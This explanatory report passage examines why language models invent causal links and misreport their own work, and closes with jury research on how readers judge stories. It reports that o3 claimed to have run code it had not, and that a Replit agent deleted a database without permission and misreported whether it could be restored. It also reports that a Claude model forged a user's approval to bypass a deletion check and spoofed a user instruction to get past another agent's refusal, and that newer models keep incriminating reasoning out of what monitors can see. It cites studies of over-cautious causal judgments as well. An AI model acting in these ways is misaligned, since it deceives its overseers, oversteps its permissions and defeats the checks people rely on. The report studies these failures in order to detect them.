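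## Stories and conversations: tests of why models add causes

In the Carnegie Mellon experiment, a model wrote that an assault victim had refused to go to a medical facility. It is hard to tell why from one report. The model may have added the refusal because that is a common reason for not going, because a reason makes the story smoother, or because it learned in training that giving an answer is rewarded more than leaving one out. These causes may act together in real reports, so researchers try to separate them with short texts in which they can change one thing at a time.

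The explanations lead to different predictions. If the story form is responsible, a model that tells fewer stories should make fewer things up. If models are drawing ordinary inferences from context, their additions should match what usually happens in similar situations. If models guess because guessing is rewarded, they should guess less when wrong answers are penalized.

### Do story-like answers contain more errors?

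The case against the story form starts with Sui and colleagues' 2024 finding that hallucinated replies were more story-like than truthful ones. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had marked as stories or non-stories, then scored each reply by the probability the classifier gave to "story". The score therefore measures resemblance to a Reddit story, not the number of causal claims. "I went to Rome last spring and loved it" might score high without making a causal claim.

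In a third data set, BEGIN, the difference was about as large as in FaithDial, with averages of 0.658 for hallucinated replies and 0.561 for truthful ones. For any single reply this is still a weak signal. According to the researchers' regression on 43,842 replies, the chance that a reply carries a hallucination label rises from about 59% at the lowest possible story score to 73% at the highest. (Most of the replies carried such a label, so the figures start high.)

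They measured coherence with a second classifier, trained on conversations that other researchers had deliberately made incoherent. The story score accounted for almost none of the variation in coherence (pseudo-R² of 0.004). The regression also relates coherence to story-likeness rather than to truth, so it only indirectly supports their claim that hallucinated answers are more coherent than true ones.

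Sui and colleagues think the tendency has uses as well as drawbacks. They describe confabulation as an impulse to arrange the available information into a self-consistent story, even when there isn't enough of it. People do this too, to make sense of events and to be understood. The researchers worry that training it out of a model would remove something useful for tasks such as creative writing and legal analogies. It can also help an investigation. SherAgent found the malicious archive only because a model had guessed at the history of a renamed file. This is a reason to let a model suggest links, but not to present its suggestions as findings.

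The correlation doesn't show that storytelling causes errors, either. Each added detail gives a reply another chance to be wrong and often makes it more like a story, so added detail could explain the correlation. In FaithDial, annotators rewrote the false replies to make them faithful, and the rewritten versions scored lower for story-likeness. Deleting a made-up anecdote would have made a reply both more accurate and less story-like.

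A better test is to suppress a model's storytelling and see whether it makes fewer things up. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) came close to this in October with *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*. In two small open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they found patterns of internal activity that grew stronger as a passage became more story-like. They switched off these patterns (2,529 in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama) and compared the effect with that of switching off the same number at random.

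Switching off the patterns most closely tied to characters made Llama's writing less like a story. When the researchers asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama normally wrote about swerving away from a car and falling off. With those patterns switched off, it wrote that repairing a bicycle requires patience and that the first step is to identify the problem. Three of the researchers compared 90 pairs of stories, each with one story written with the character patterns switched off and one with random patterns switched off, without knowing which was which. In 78 pairs, the majority judged the story with random patterns switched off to be more story-like.

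The effect on false answers was much less clear. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with switching off random patterns:

| Test | What the model should prefer | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | A true answer over a common misconception | +2.8 ± 2.2 | +2.5 ± 2.2 |
| FaithDial | A reply faithful to the supplied facts over a hallucinated one | −2.0 ± 1.2 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
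| BEGIN | A reply the evidence supports over one it does not | +0.5 ± 1.6 | +0.5 ± 1.4 |

TruthfulQA shows small gains, barely larger than their margins of error, but it tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, which has little to do with filling gaps. FaithDial is more relevant, and Gemma got slightly worse on it. However, the models chose between ready-made replies, and a model that writes its own account might behave differently, as might a larger one. For now, the evidence that the story form itself produces false links is weak.

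### Inferring "their son"

Summaries of conversations give better evidence for ordinary inference. In one conversation, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late, and they argue about who can pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". This is probably right, but neither of them says it, and Johnny could be Betsy's child from an earlier marriage.

*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) calls this a circumstantial inference, a statement that the circumstances suggest but no direct evidence supports. Two linguists marked unsupported passages in summaries that GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca, wrote of everyday conversations. About 38% of the errors were circumstantial inferences, compared with 1% in summaries by BART, an older model trained specifically for this kind of summary.

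More than half of the older model's errors were instead logical ones, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced "not", against 17% for the newer models. GPT-4 also made fewer errors overall, with something unsupported in about 23% of its summaries. So the newer models were better at following a conversation, and a larger share of their remaining errors were plausible enough for a reader to miss. One researcher sorted all the errors into types, so the exact shares depend on that person's judgement.

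The researchers explain the inferences with the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. Betsy doesn't tell Greg that Johnny is their son because Greg already knows. The obvious assumption about what a conversation leaves out is therefore often correct, and a reader who never made such assumptions would struggle to follow conversations.

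People in conversation leave out what they expect listeners to infer, so listeners have good reason to fill the gaps. That reason doesn't apply when a model reads a log, which contains only what a system was set up to record. The shop's log doesn't mention a leak because nothing was recording leaks, so the omission isn't evidence of one. Body-camera audio is somewhere in between. People at an arrest don't describe what everyone present can see, so some of what they leave out is obvious to them, but it may not be what a model would assume.

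Ferracane and colleagues accept that many circumstantial inferences are harmless and that the stakes depend on the setting. Guessing at a family relationship usually matters little, but it is more serious to infer from a doctor's talk about blood sugar that the patient has diabetes.

Models sometimes invent the evidence as well. *TRAPSBench*, an August 2026 benchmark, asked six models questions about videos that did not contain the answer. Depending on the model, between 87% and 99% of the confident but unsupported answers described something the video did not show. These answers are more like the invented database crash at 10:06 than the supposed leak. The form of the question may be part of the reason, since a definite answer about an unseen event needs an observation to support it, while a summary is complete without the word "son".

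### Taking the earlier event for the cause

Version 2.4 seems like the cause of the exhausted database partly because it was deployed first. Earlier work cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) had already found that models performed close to chance when inferring causation from correlation. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model also infers cause from order when it knows nothing else about the events. They trained Llama 2 on thousands of short texts about made-up events with names like "event1". A sentence such as "event1 preceded event2" rules out event2 as the cause of event1 but leaves open whether event1 caused event2.

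At first the model learned little more than which event each sentence mentioned first. After training on sentences that put the earlier event first, it identified the correct cause in 93% of cases when the test wording kept that order ("event1 causes event2"), but in only 2% when the wording reversed it ("event2 is caused by event1"). The researchers then varied the training sentences so that either event could be mentioned first. This weakened the model's reliance on order of mention but exposed another habit, the post hoc fallacy of assuming that the earlier event caused the later one.

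In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) gave models documents to read rather than training them on sentences. They had models write short narratives around a known chain of causes, told either forwards or backwards. In one backwards narrative, a charity fundraiser is possible because of a successful wine tasting, which came about because of an art exhibition. The text states every cause outright. Readers who had not seen the chains reconstructed them correctly from 98 of 100 narratives.

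GPT-4o answered questions about causes very well when the narrative ran forwards, but less accurately when it ran backwards, and its accuracy fell further as the chain of causes got longer. Asking the model to reason step by step made little difference. But when the researchers had it write out the whole chain and then read the answers directly off that chain, it did as well on backward narratives as on forward ones. The improvement vanished when they gave the model both its chain and the narrative and asked the questions again. GPT-4o could evidently extract the stated causes, but it seems to have gone back to the shortcut whenever it answered with the narrative in front of it.

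A test of models newer than GPT-4o covers the order of events in time but not their causes. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 passages, many with flashbacks, and asked five models how each pair of events in a passage related in time. Each model also received a list of the events, so both the order of the passage and the order of the list could mislead it.

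DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 91% to 92% of its before-and-after answers right when at most one cue was misleading. When both were, it got 74% right and GPT-6-Luna fell to 71%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite relied mainly on the list, and was right only 38% or 23% of the time when the list was out of order. These figures exclude pairs for which a model gave no usable answer, which were common in long passages. Several of the models are cheaper, faster versions, so the strongest current models may do better.

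Most logs are already in time order, so flashbacks are a bigger risk in the material that investigators add. Suppose an engineer at the shop writes in a chat at 10:20 that she had already seen the database struggling at 09:50. Version 2.4 went live at 09:58, so her observation would show that it didn't start the trouble. A model that placed her observation at 10:20, when she sent the message, would lose the most useful clue in the file.

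### Familiar causes and stated ones

Besides order, models can use general knowledge as a shortcut. Yamin and colleagues also wrote narratives in which the stated causes conflict with what usually happens. In one, a stressful job leads to a lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful. According to the narrative, the job led to her happiness, but a model that relies on general knowledge will say that it didn't.

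They repeated the test with chains of causes from a database built from web pages, using either sentences that a model wrote or the original sentences:

| Narrative | Question | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Answer read off an extracted chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | Fits general knowledge | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by a model | Conflicts with it | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
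| Original sentences | Fits general knowledge | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Original sentences | Conflicts with it | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

For yes-or-no questions, 52.1% is barely better than chance. Some of the errors are debatable because the answer key counts indirect causes as causes. One chain runs from streambank erosion to higher prices, and a sensible reader might doubt that the erosion causes the higher prices even if each step sounds true. Still, the models were given the relevant text, and step-by-step reasoning recovered only a little of the lost accuracy.

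General knowledge has even more influence when models narrate a log like the shop's. The models sometimes overrode the cause stated in Yamin's narratives. The checkout log records no cause, so nothing in it conflicts with the assumption that new code breaks things.

Models can also miss conflicts within the text. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) used 25 pairs of stories that differ only in a few sentences. Mary orders a cheeseburger in both versions, but in one she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity could tell the two versions apart about 80% of the time at the point where the cheeseburger or its equivalent appears. By the end of the story, their accuracy for the smaller models was close to chance.

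The models' ratings distinguished coherent from incoherent stories less well than their internal activity would suggest. On a scale from 1 to 7, a small Qwen 2.5 model gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. The larger Llama 3.1 did best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61. Reasoning before answering helped one small model considerably (6.17 against 5.00) but barely helped another (6.17 against 5.97).

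The models were also more sensitive to things like rain in a desert than to Mary's cheeseburger, while human readers show no such difference. Desert rain looks odd from general knowledge alone, but the cheeseburger looks odd only if the reader knows from the story that Mary is a vegetarian. A timeline can contain the same kind of contradiction. If a model writes that an engineer restarted the database at 10:11 and later writes that the restart was automatic, each sentence is ordinary on its own, and the same model may miss the conflict in a final read-through.

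*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) suggests calling an error a "semantic illusion" when the model has the relevant information and still gets the answer wrong, and using "confabulation" only when the knowledge is missing. The distinction is useful in an investigation because the remedies differ. The missing table in the banking study would have shown which record the agent cited, but more records would not help a model that had already read about Mary's diet.

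### The value of a guess

None of this explains why a model answers when it could say that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess scores p points on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining, however small p is.

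The result changes if a wrong answer costs points. With a penalty of k points, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)k,

which is above zero only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). To make a model answer only when it is more than t confident, the penalty should therefore be t / (1 − t). A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9.

Suppose a model reading the checkout log is 60% sure that version 2.4 used up the connections, and 95% sure that running out of connections caused the errors:

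| Cost of a wrong answer | Blaming version 2.4 (60% sure) | Blaming exhaustion for the errors (95% sure) | "Cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 point | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 points | −0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 9 points | −3.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

With no penalty, the model should state both links. With a penalty of 3 points, it should state the strong link and abstain on the weak one, roughly as a careful engineer would. Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to include the confidence threshold for answering. They want this in the main tests that companies compete on, since a few specialised hallucination tests won't outweigh the rest. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

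The way written accounts are graded may add to the incentive. If a grader checks a timeline only for the true cause, a model can gain but not lose by including more possible causes and links. DiagChain's grounding score has a similar weakness because it ignores unmatched steps.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that some errors would occur even without such tests. Before any fine-tuning, a model learns patterns from a large body of text, but some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every birthday in the text is correct. The question of what used up the shop's connections is somewhat similar, since nothing else in the file determines the answer.

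The calculation shows what behaviour would maximise a model's score. It doesn't measure how much test scores contribute to guessing in real models. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

### How often models guess

Capable models differ a good deal in how often they guess. On the Artificial Analysis test of factual recall, the hallucination rate was 51% for GPT-6 Astra, 88% for the older Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined. If a model with a rate of 50% answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, it gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20.

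These rates concern recalled facts, not links in a timeline. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate in a 2026 ranking from Artificial Analysis, at 1%. Differences in training are the most likely reason that capable models guess at such different rates, but the figures don't show which differences matter.

The same model can also switch between guessing and declining. *The Character of Confabulation* sorts a model's errors into the two clinical kinds of confabulation, spontaneous and provoked. It uses features from a 1987 study by Michael Kopelman, in which spontaneous confabulation was more confident and elaborate. The paper measures how certain the model was of its words, how much it elaborated, and how far its stated confidence exceeded its accuracy. Its labels agreed fairly well with human labels on 50 examples (kappa = 0.71).

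The model was a small version of DeepSeek-R1 answering trivia questions. With its reasoning switched off, it declined 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question and got 17% right, but 66% of its answers were confabulations, 29% spontaneous and 37% provoked. On a test that counts only correct answers, the model would score higher with reasoning on. But if each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score at best −49 on 100 questions with reasoning on, and at worst −25 with reasoning off.

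This result comes from one very small model and 200 answers, and the effect doesn't seem to be general. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 4 to 13 percentage points better at abstaining on the video questions in *TRAPSBench* when it reasoned before answering.

Models can also be too cautious. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) tested them on 454 short cases written by experts. On the simplest type, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the valid claims. On questions about what would have happened otherwise, GPT-5.2 said the answer depended on unstated conditions 92% of the time. It correctly rejected only 20% of the invalid claims on these questions, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. A model like this might refuse to connect the exhausted database with the failed checkouts, even though the log supports that connection well. Simply training models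 to abstain more could therefore replace unsupported causal claims with excessive caution.

Chang also found that models often gave up a correct rejection when the user challenged it. An engineer who asks "So it was the deployment, right?" may get a yes even if the log doesn't support it.

### Which gaps, and with what

The banking study helps distinguish between the explanations, because its models usually abstained when a document was missing but guessed when a link was missing. An incentive to guess would apply equally to both gaps, so it can explain why models guess at all, but not why they treated the two gaps differently.

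Inference from context explains this better. The bill with the account number was an obvious guess at what the agent had cited, while nothing in the packet suggested what the customer had written. The conversation summaries support this explanation, since "their son" is what most readers would assume. Yamin's narratives also support it, because accuracy dropped when the stated cause was unfamiliar. The cheeseburger example fits too, since models that had stopped accounting for Mary's diet treated her meal as normal. The experiments on order support a cruder version, in which the model relies on position and needs almost no knowledge of the events.

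The story form has the least support as an explanation for why models add causes. Sui's correlation is real but small, and when Liu and colleagues suppressed storytelling, false answers did not reliably become less common. A weaker version of the idea may still be right. People who ask for a narrative are asking for connected events, and a model that would leave a gap in a table may add a cause when writing a paragraph. None of these experiments compared the two formats on the same incomplete record.

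Researchers could test this on the checkout log. They could vary whether the model writes a paragraph or a table, whether the prompt announces a penalty for wrong links, and whether the log says "Version 2.4 goes live" or names an event that means nothing to the model. If replacing the event reduced blame for the 09:58 entry more than the other changes did, familiarity would be the main reason for the false link. If the model still blamed that entry as often after the replacement, it would probably be relying on order alone.

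## AI agents' accounts of their own work

An agent that has finished a job usually reports what it changed, which tests it ran and why it chose one course over another. But a language model remembers nothing of a session apart from the text it receives at each step, and some of that text may be gone by the time someone asks what it did. Its account may therefore be no better than that of a model reading someone else's logs, even though the agent did the work itself.

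Suppose an AI agent restarted the shop's database at 10:11, and the owner asks it that evening why. Earlier steps may have dropped out of its working text. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session runs long, the software around it cuts the oldest material or has a model summarize it, which engineers call compaction. Say the agent looked at the list of open connections at 10:09, and the summary reads "version 2.4 leaked connections, so restarted the database". The list might have shown that the sales report held most of the connections, but it is gone. In the morning the agent only inferred the leak, but by evening it reads it in its own notes as a fact. Later summaries will build on this one, so the mistake can last for the rest of the session. A fairly simple remedy is to save every command and its output outside the working text and have the agent look them up before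 it answers.

An agent's history may include its actions but not its reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some systems delete it before the next turn. In such a system, if the agent considered the sales report at 10:08 and ruled it out, it will later see the restart in its history but not the reason for it, and will have to infer the reason as an outsider would. Keeping the reasoning and giving it back to the agent closes this gap to the extent that the written reasoning reflects what drove the choice.

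No text records the computation inside the model that produced its words, so saving more logs won't reveal it. Someone has to look inside the model or rerun the case with one thing changed. For example, they could give the agent the same log without the 09:58 deployment and see whether it still blames a leak.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ widely from the computation it performed. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced patterns of activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the 1.

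Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why a model's account of its own work can be wrong. The model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do them without such a guide. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described how a person would do it. It wasn't necessarily hiding anything, since nothing in its text showed how it had done the sum.

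The same researchers asked for the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't easily work out. It sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that would lead there. The missing trace is weaker evidence than the addition result, because their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts. But the method did find the intermediate step when the model took the square root of 0.64, so it can detect a calculation of that kind. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours, so the method is too slow to check a day's work by an agent.

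### A laptop that o3 didn't have

In April 2025 the non-profit research lab Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Transluce's testers had noticed o3 describing actions it could not have taken. They had another language model question o3 in many more conversations, where o3 had no tool for running code, and used software to search the transcripts for similar claims.

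o3 often claimed to have run code when it had not. In one conversation, a user asked for a large prime number, and o3 said it had tested its answer with a Python program. When the user objected that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake, and later said it had lost the real prime when it closed the program. In another conversation, it said it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT. The closed program explained away a problem in o3's account, as the adopted children did in Henry's story.

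Transluce, which had no access to o3's training, hypothesized several causes: training that rewards guessing, training with tools that are unavailable in use, and the deletion of o3's reasoning between turns, which left it with no record of how it had reached earlier answers. The deletion better explains o3's defense of its claim than the claim itself, because o3 would need its earlier reasoning to report how it found a number, but not to recognize that it has no laptop.

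### The rollback that worked

Also in 2025, in July, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr. What the agent told him afterwards can be compared with other evidence:

| The agent's statement | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| It had run a command without permission | Lemkin's instructions forbade changes without permission, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion |
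| It could not restore the database, because it had destroyed every version | Lemkin tried the rollback, and it worked |
| It had "panicked" on seeing an empty database | None |

Lemkin's post about the rollback, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, is the best source for the second row. Fortune (2025) reports instead that he recovered the data manually, and that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The Stack quotes a description, apparently from Replit's documentation, of a rollback feature that covers database changes. Searching the documentation might therefore have corrected the agent's answer.

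Before the data was recovered, Analytics India Magazine had reported that the deletion could not be reversed, citing the AI's "own logs" as confirmation. The report was using the agent's statement as evidence that the statement was true. The agent's claim that it panicked is different because no command or output could show panic. People who wreck a database often say they panicked, so the word fits the situation, much as "carrying the 1" fits an explanation of addition.

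According to the description that The Stack quotes, rollback also covers the "AI conversation context". If so, restoring the data could remove part of the record of how the agent lost it, so an investigator should copy the conversation first.

### Rates of false reports in 2026

All three of these models are old by now. The most direct recent figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September. (A system card is a company's account of the tests it ran before release.) Anthropic used an automated classifier to flag training sessions in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks that the models shared, the rates were:

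| Model | Sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46% |
| More recent models | 0.16% to 0.30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.18% |

The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are higher. It also looks for contradictions, and can miss an unsupported reason for a choice if nothing contradicts it. Very few of the faulty claims in the phone reports contradicted the evidence, so a count of contradictions could miss most of the faults that matter in a timeline.

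In a harder test, the model has to summarise a finished coding session containing failures that a user would probably overlook, such as a test that did not pass. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a vendor's reading of Anthropic's June system card, Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time and Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time. Sonnet 4.6 scores only 0.46% on the other measure, but most ordinary sessions contain nothing embarrassing to leave out, while every session in the harder test apparently contains something. The harder test also gives the model the whole session, so missing text can't explain the omissions, and better records alone would not have prevented them.

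Newer models look clearly better on both measures. Anthropic also had an investigator model probe each Claude model in about 4,100 simulated sessions. It found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had finished a task, or to misstate the contents of a file or what a user had said. Another Claude model judged the sessions, and the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

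*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5, the model before 5.1. The recurring failures included presenting guesses as facts and skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort.

OpenAI's published figures aren't directly comparable with these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That category is much broader than false reports, so the two cards can't show whose agents describe their work more accurately.

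Agents lose the most text in long sessions, for which there is also the least evidence. Anthropic simulates compaction in its scenarios but lists very long sessions among the blind spots, and warns that compaction can change how a model acts. GPT-4's unsupported additions to its summaries of everyday conversations give some idea of the risk, but its error rate may not carry over, because GPT-4 is much older and coding sessions differ from everyday conversations. Still, an agent that compacts its session several times has several chances to make such an error.

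### Mistake or lie

A model that gives a false report may have filled a gap in good faith, or it may have had the truth available and stated something else. Anthropic calls its classifier's category "lying about its own work", but a contradiction between the report and the model's actions doesn't show which happened.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model asserts under pressure with the belief it states without that pressure. A false statement that matches a mistaken belief counts against accuracy but not honesty. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. On this kind of test, Mythos 5.1 does worse than recent Claude models because it more often follows instructions to say something it knows is false when it judges the harm to be low. So a model can misreport its own work less often and still be more willing to lie when told to.

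Three incidents from Anthropic's internal monitoring of Fable 5.1 show how much the surrounding evidence varies:

- The model was supposed to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it made up, had written "well done Claude!", and it reset the count.
- A check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion. The model supplied a quotation that began "Bypass limit for deletes please", which the user had never written. It had already mentioned deleting the job, whose computing power its experiment needed.
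- A second agent refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user. The model's reasoning noted that an instruction placed in the opening prompt might pass as the user's. It then started a new agent with a message claiming to come from the user.

Deceit is hard to deny in the last incident, because the model explained in its reasoning how the message would work. The invented praise looks more like confusion, since the model gained nothing obvious from it. The forged approval is harder to classify. Its convenience is suspicious, but a model that expected approval might also have filled in the words. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and erratic behavior like the invented praise in fewer than 0.001%.

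Replit's agent made a false statement about the rollback that made the damage look worse than it was. That would be an odd thing to lie about, so it seems more likely that the agent didn't know about the feature, though the transcript can't prove it.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows whether a false account was deliberate. Halstead and Westover gave OpenAI's o3-mini tasks it couldn't do, such as carrying out a long algorithm by hand, and report that its reasoning frequently revealed intentional deception. But reasoning that shows no deception doesn't prove good faith. OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, describes signs of concealment in the model's internal activity during forbidden actions, even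 when its written reasoning showed none. Anthropic reports "knowing fabrication" in Mythos 5.1 based on similar evidence. Collecting such evidence requires access to the model's internals, which outside investigators rarely have, and the patterns still need interpretation.

An investigator without that access can rerun the question. If the agent corrects itself when the missing steps are restored, the gap in its text probably caused the error. If it repeats the false claim even with the contradicting record in its text, or makes the claim only when the truth would count against it, deceit becomes more likely. One rerun proves little, because the same model can answer the same question differently.

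### Looking for the words in the record

Whatever the motive, the safest check is to compare the agent's account with a saved record of what it did. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Huawei that automates a version of this check by tracing a user's complaint back through the agent's saved steps. In the paper's example, a user asks why the agent used 40 when the configuration specifies 42. The agent had assumed 40 without looking at step 5, reused the number at step 12, and presented the wrong result at step 20.

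A language model proposes which steps introduced the error, passed it on or revealed it. For each piece of evidence, it must give the number of a step, the part of the step it is citing (such as the user's message) and a quotation. Ordinary code then searches that part for the quotation. If the code can't match any of the quotations behind a statement, the system discards the statement. It also replaces each accepted quotation with the exact words of the record, which corrects small misquotations.

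This guards well against invented steps, but the system may still name a real step that wasn't the cause of the failure. It identified the decisive error in 44% of 126 short sessions. On 58 longer ones, its accuracy ranged from 22% to 31% across five underlying models. In 50 telecommunications sessions, it found at least one true root cause 47% of the time, but only about a fifth of the steps it named were root causes, a slightly smaller share than with two simpler methods.

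The system also applies a looser standard to connections between steps than to the steps themselves. When it can't trace a connection to evidence in the record, it keeps the connection but multiplies its weight by 0.4. That may be sensible when searching for suspects, but the reader of a finished timeline would need to know which connections had reduced weights.

Jiang and colleagues check a second model's diagnosis, but the same lookup would work on the agent's own report. The claim "I ran the tests and they passed" should match a command and its output. Checking the user's actual messages would have exposed the forged approval. The search must exclude the agent's own messages and summaries, or o3 could have supported its claim about Python by quoting itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training models to report when they take shortcuts or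 break instructions. These reports could help a checker decide where to look, but they are still the model's own statements and need the same lookup.

If the software logs every command and the log contains no Python command, an agent that claims to have run Python did not run it through that software. The shop's database log is missing, so the lack of an entry does not rule out a crash at 10:06. Reasons are the hardest part of an account to check. A full record could show that the agent opened the list of connections at 10:09 and restarted the database two minutes later, but not that it restarted the database because of the list. A timeline should therefore present that reason as the agent's own explanation.

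## How readers judge a fluent account

Presenting a reason as "the agent's own explanation" helps only if readers then trust it less than a log entry. Whether they would depends on how people judge accounts in general. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s, often with murder trials, using accounts written by people. Experiments on text from language models came much later and mostly use quiz questions, so the two kinds of evidence are best kept separate.

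### One trial in four arrangements

Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, tested whether jurors favour the side whose story is easier to put together. They reduced the evidence from a real murder trial to 100 sentences, 50 for the prosecution and 50 for the defense, and played a recording to 130 students. Each student then chose between verdicts of murder and not guilty by reason of self-defense.

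All the students heard the same sentences, with the prosecution's first. Only the order within each side varied. Story order followed the events as they happened, while witness order followed the testimony at the original trial, which was not chronological.

| Prosecution evidence | Defense evidence | Students choosing murder |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
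| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

The largest difference is 47 percentage points. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had 32 or 33 students, and the 95% interval around that difference is roughly 26 to 68 points. Even a 26-point difference would be large for a change that added no evidence.

Presenting evidence in story order helped each side, whichever order the other side used. When both sides used story order, the gains largely cancelled out, so the verdicts were most one-sided when only one side used it. Someone reading a timeline after an outage usually sees only one side's evidence arranged as a story. The checkout paragraph tells a complete story about version 2.4, while the sales report appears only in a calendar that the reader may never open.

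Pennington and Hastie had already found that jurors tend to think they recognise sentences that were never in the evidence if the sentences fit the story behind their verdict, much as Bower's students remembered unstated steps of a routine. That result left open whether the story had produced the verdict, because a juror could decide first and make up a story afterwards. The experiment with the two orders largely settles this, since the researchers chose the order and the verdicts changed with it. It doesn't show that story order made the verdicts worse, because, as *Jury Decision Making* points out, nobody knows the right verdict in most cases.

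### Why the honest version convinces less

Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, describe what makes a juror accept a story and feel sure of it. Their standards can be applied to two accounts of the checkout outage, the original paragraph and an honest version that says the records do not show whether version 2.4 or the sales report used up the connections:

| Standard | What it requires | Original paragraph | Honest version |
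|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The story accounts for the evidence | All five log entries | All five log entries |
| Consistency | It contradicts neither itself nor accepted evidence | Met | Met |
| Plausibility | It fits what usually happens | New code often breaks things | Both candidates are ordinary |
| Completeness | It has all the expected parts, joined together | Runs from cause to recovery | Has no settled cause |
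| Uniqueness | No other story is as coherent | Offers one explanation | Offers two |

The honest version does worse on completeness and uniqueness, although the records support it better. Hastie and Pennington say that a story is less convincing when many of its links are missing or attributed to coincidence. None of the five standards measures whether the narrator had a record for each link. In a separate article for judges, *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, they conclude that jurors give too little weight to the credibility of sources and to the strength of the steps from evidence to conclusion.

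Training may help with this. In the same article, four trial judges who worked through two of the researchers' cases also built stories, but they spent much more time than the jurors on credibility and the inferential steps. Four judges are too few to establish much, and Hastie and Pennington still expect that a well-formed story can influence judges.

The model also supports a simple precaution, telling the rival story in full. When the prosecution's evidence was in story order, putting the defense's evidence in story order too cut the share of murder verdicts from 78% to 59%. Similarly, a sentence explaining how the 10:00 report could have used up the connections might make a reader less confident that a leak did, even without words like "possibly". An internal outage report rarely has an opponent to supply the rival story, as a trial does. In the Simpson case, according to Hastie and Pennington,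 the prosecution committed early to a detailed account of the investigation, and the defense gained by exposing many small inconsistencies in it.

### An earthquake makes a flood seem likelier

Adding a cause to an account gives it another way to be wrong. If A is a possible cause of B, then B happens either with A or without it, so

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B without A) ≥ P(A and B).

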